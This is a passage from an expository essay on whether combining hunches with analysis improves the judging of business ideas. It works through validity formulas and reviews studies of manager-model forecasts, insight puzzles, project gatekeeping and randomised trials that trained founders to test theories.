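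### Why two weak judgments can be better than one

Suppose someone gives every idea two scores, one from a hunch and one from an analysis. The hunch has validity *r*₁, the analysis has validity *r*₂, and the correlation between the two scores is *c*. We rescale both scores and the ideas' eventual value to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average each idea's two scores.

1. The covariance of the averaged score with the value is (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2, because each score contributes half.
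2. The variance of the averaged score is (1 + 1 + 2*c*)/4, or (1 + *c*)/2. It is less than 1 unless the two scores always agree, because some of their errors cancel.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations, so the combined validity is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2(1 + *c*))

This is the earlier formula for panels of judges, applied to two judges who may differ in skill. If both scores have a validity of 0.3 and correlate at 0.2, their average has a validity of 0.39. If they correlate at 0.8, the average has a validity of only 0.32.

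An equal mix can also be worse than analysis alone. The last column of the table shows the validity with the best possible weights, which a company could estimate only from a long record of past scores and results.

| Analysis | Hunch | Correlation between them | Equal mix | Best possible mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
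| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

When the two scores correlate at 0.2, averaging beats analysis alone only if the hunch is at least 55% as valid as the analysis. When they correlate at 0.8, the hunch must be at least 90% as valid. Someone whose hunches don't predict success, as the judges' scores in the Nigerian business-plan competition didn't, should use the analysis alone.

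The third row uses the same validities as the earlier example of a publisher choosing among ten manuscripts. Adding the editor's hunch to the sales analysis raises validity from 0.30 to 0.31, which is worth about £800. The gain is small, but the hunch costs nothing because the editor has to read the manuscripts anyway.

The gain depends heavily on keeping the two judgments independent. An editor who reads the sales analysis first will probably have a gut feeling close to its conclusion, which raises *c* and removes most of the benefit. It is better to write the hunch down before reading the analysis, or to get it from a different person. In the experiment by Eling and colleagues, the same person used both methods on the same 48 attributes and gave a single final rating, so the two judgments were probably far from independent. If *c* was 0.8, the expected gain in validity is so small that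 researchers would need scores and results for nearly 3,000 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Managers and models

Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tested such combinations on real business forecasts in a 1990 paper subtitled *50% Model + 50% Manager*. They compared managers' forecasts with those of statistical models in five tasks, involving catalogue sales of fashion items and the use of money-off coupons. In all five, a combination of the two forecasts did better than either alone. On average, the combination explained nine percentage points more of the variation than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%.

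These figures imply that the better single forecast explained about 56% of the variation (a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome) and the combination about 65% (a correlation of 0.81). If managers and models were about equally accurate and had equal weight, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.7 between their forecasts. Averaging two forecasts can therefore improve accuracy even when they are strongly correlated.

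This seems to conflict with Goldberg's study of clinicians, in which a simple model of each clinician did better than the clinician. But the clinicians and the models had the same test profiles, so the clinicians added little except inconsistency. A fashion buyer may know things that are missing from the data, such as that a rival has just brought out a similar dress. Managers are worth including to the extent that they have such knowledge.

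Blattberg and Hoch's managers also had much better conditions for learning than people who screen new ideas. They forecast many similar items and found out fairly soon how each one had sold. Among the follow-up studies of grants, inventions and start-ups, the highest correlation was 0.38, about half that of these forecasts. Averaging still helps when both judgments are that weak, but a company has more reason to check first whether its managers' hunches have any predictive value.

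### Sudden answers to puzzles

Puzzle experiments are often cited as evidence that hunches are accurate. In four experiments led by the psychologist Carola Salvi, people had 15 or 16 seconds to solve each puzzle. One type gave three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). After each answer, participants reported whether it had come suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. In *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, Otto reports that sudden answers to word and picture puzzles were more often correct. The experiments were fairly small, and Scientific American reports that one had 38 participants. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* found the same pattern in more than 420 people for each of three types of puzzle.

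| Puzzles | Sudden answers correct | Step-by-step answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi: words | 94% | 78% |
| Salvi: pictures | 78% | 42% |
| Larger study: three words needing a fourth | 63% | 38% |
| Larger study: TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| Larger study: LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Guessing explains part of the difference. People waiting for a sudden answer have nothing to offer until it comes, so they tend to miss the deadline. People working step by step can give a half-finished answer as time runs out. In Salvi's word puzzles, 34% of the answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late errors came from step-by-step thinking. Suppose fully worked-out answers are right 90% of the time and last-second guesses 10% of the time. If 15% of step-by-step answers are such guesses, their overall accuracy is 78%, the figure in the table.

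The percentages also leave out unanswered puzzles. Someone who waits for inspiration and answers 10 puzzles out of 50, nine of them correctly, is 90% accurate but has solved fewer puzzles than someone who answers 40 and gets 24 right. An investor can wait like this if there are always more deals to consider, but a manager who must choose one of this year's five proposals can't.

The feeling of insight may also result from having found the right answer. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* links the feeling to accuracy in several kinds of puzzle, but acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two explanations. Anyone who thinks of "apple" can check it against the three words in a second, and the perfect fit may produce the "aha". A founder who suddenly feels sure that people will pay for a new service cannot check the idea until customers have seen it.

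Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *Intuitive Insight*, studied intuition without relying on people's reports of how they think. In two experiments with 100 participants each, people first had to answer three-word puzzles within eight or six seconds while remembering a pattern of marks on a grid, which left them little capacity for deliberation. They could then take as long as they liked to give a final answer. When the final answer was right, the rushed one had usually been right too. Answering twice did not seem to distort the results, because final accuracy was 65% and 67%, close to the 63% of a separate group who answered only once.

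These results fit Herbert Simon's view of intuition as recognition. People solved a puzzle intuitively more often when there were fewer plausible words to search, and those whose memory for words was organised more efficiently did better at the rushed stage. By analogy, an editor who has read thousands of crime novels may spot a promising one in minutes, but this gives no reason to expect the editor's quick judgements to be accurate for a kind of book that nobody has published before. The results do not support unconscious thought theory, because participants did not have minutes in which to think unconsciously.

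### Dropping a failing project

Companies that develop products usually review each project at several checkpoints, or gates, where a manager decides whether it should continue. These *gatekeepers* often keep failing projects alive, a mistake known as *escalation of commitment*. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* (2018) tested whether this mistake depends on how gatekeepers think. Those who usually think rationally were less likely to escalate than those who usually follow their intuition. Because the two groups might also differ in other ways, such as training, a further experiment put experienced practitioners into a rational or intuitive frame of mind at random before they made their decisions. The rational frame of mind reduced escalation.

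Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause and effect than a survey would be. The paper recommends choosing gatekeepers partly by their thinking style, training them to think rationally, and using decision rules and templates more.

But a gatekeeper also has to let good projects continue, and someone who cancels everything never escalates. Suppose 20 projects reach a gate, of which 15 will fail and five will succeed if they continue. A strict gatekeeper stops 12 of the failures and four of the successes, while a lenient one stops nine of the failures and one of the successes. The strict gatekeeper lets through half as many failures, three instead of six, but loses three more successes. The lenient one therefore does better whenever a success earns more than a failure costs. To find out whether rational thinking makes gatekeepers more accurate or merely stricter, researchers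 would have to include projects that deserve to continue.

The difference matters most when a few successes pay for everything else, as they did for the angel investors who relied on gut feeling. Rational gatekeepers may suit a firm improving its washing machines and intuitive ones an investor in very young companies, but no experiment has compared them in both settings.

### Teaching founders to test theories

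The largest experiments on how people choose among business ideas follow real firms for months. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms in Italy and Britain. Most of the firms were very young, though the London trial also included established small firms. The first trial, with 116 founders, was published separately in 2020.

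All the founders took a free business course with the same number of sessions. They learned to describe a business on one page and to collect evidence through interviews, surveys and A/B tests. Half of them, chosen at random, also learned to work like scientists. They had to state a theory of why customers would value their product, derive hypotheses from it, test them, and revise their beliefs based on the results. The other founders could use the same tools however they liked. The trials therefore compare two ways of using analysis, rather than analysis with hunches.

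Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to nine months in London and 16 months in Italy. The table shows how much higher the figures were for founders with the scientific training.

| Trial | Firms | Abandoned the project (percentage points) | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | +€3,254 |
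| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | +€6,999 |

The most reliable result is that founders with scientific training were more likely to abandon their projects. About 39% did so, compared with about 29% of the others, and the difference was in the same direction in all four trials. Camuffo and colleagues also report that the trained founders stopped 2.7 weeks earlier on average. This partly reflects the same result, because the calculation includes firms that never stopped, so a higher rate of stopping lowers the average.

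The results on changing course are harder to interpret. Camuffo and colleagues defined a *radical pivot* as a major change to what a firm offered or to whom. The training had no clear effect on the total number of pivots, but it raised the share of firms that pivoted exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the share that pivoted more than twice by 3.7 points. Camuffo and colleagues conclude that trained founders change course in a more focused way.

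That conclusion has changed over time. The 2020 paper reported that the training led to more pivots. An earlier draft of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer. The published version reports that the training led to one or two pivots rather than none or many. Researchers can find a pattern in a larger sample that they would miss in a small one, but if they find it after analyzing the data in several ways, they need a new trial to confirm it.

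The revenue result is the weakest. An extra €6,999 is a large gain, since the other founders earned only about €12,000 on average. Camuffo and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Their calculation treats firms with the same instructor and teaching method as one cluster, which can overstate certainty when there are few clusters. A simple comparison based on their published averages puts the probability at about 25%, with a 95% interval for the effect from a loss of roughly €5,000 to a gain of €19,000. Revenue was also extremely skewed. One firm added almost €1.5 million, enough to raise the average of a group of 380 firms by €3,900, more than half of the reported effect.

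Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training works in two ways. It makes founders more doubtful, so they require a higher chance of success before committing to an idea. Suppose founders give their current idea a 30% chance and expect the next one to have 45%. Those who require 40% switch to the next idea, while those who require 50% give up. The training also makes the search more efficient, because founders with a theory can rank their ideas and begin with the best. If the first two fail, the remaining ideas look poor, so they stop switching.

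Doubt leads to more abandoned projects and efficient search leads to fewer, so the explanation could have fitted either result. Camuffo and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the data, and they call for more direct tests of both mechanisms.

Only the second mechanism involves better forecasting, and the trials provide little evidence for it. Nobody asked the founders to predict how their ideas would do and then scored the predictions. Most founders also already had an idea when they joined, so the training came too late to improve their first choice. Giving up more often is not a sign of accuracy either, since the Canadian analysts missed more of the successes when they became harsher.

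The trials give somewhat better support for the view that founders learned more from evidence. If the training had only made founders quit more often, regardless of how good their projects were, their average revenue should have been about 14% lower than the other group's, because fewer of them were still in business. Their estimated average revenue was instead more than 50% higher. This estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the trained founders tended to drop their weaker projects or ran the remaining ones better.

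Theories made Dubova's simulated scientists search too narrowly, but a narrow search may be enough for a founder, who needs only one business that works. One founder in the London trial, who sold consumer electronics, theorized that his customers knew little about technology and just wanted their problem solved. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business, with sales of 5,000 a month. He didn't need to forecast this because he could test it with a few advertisements.
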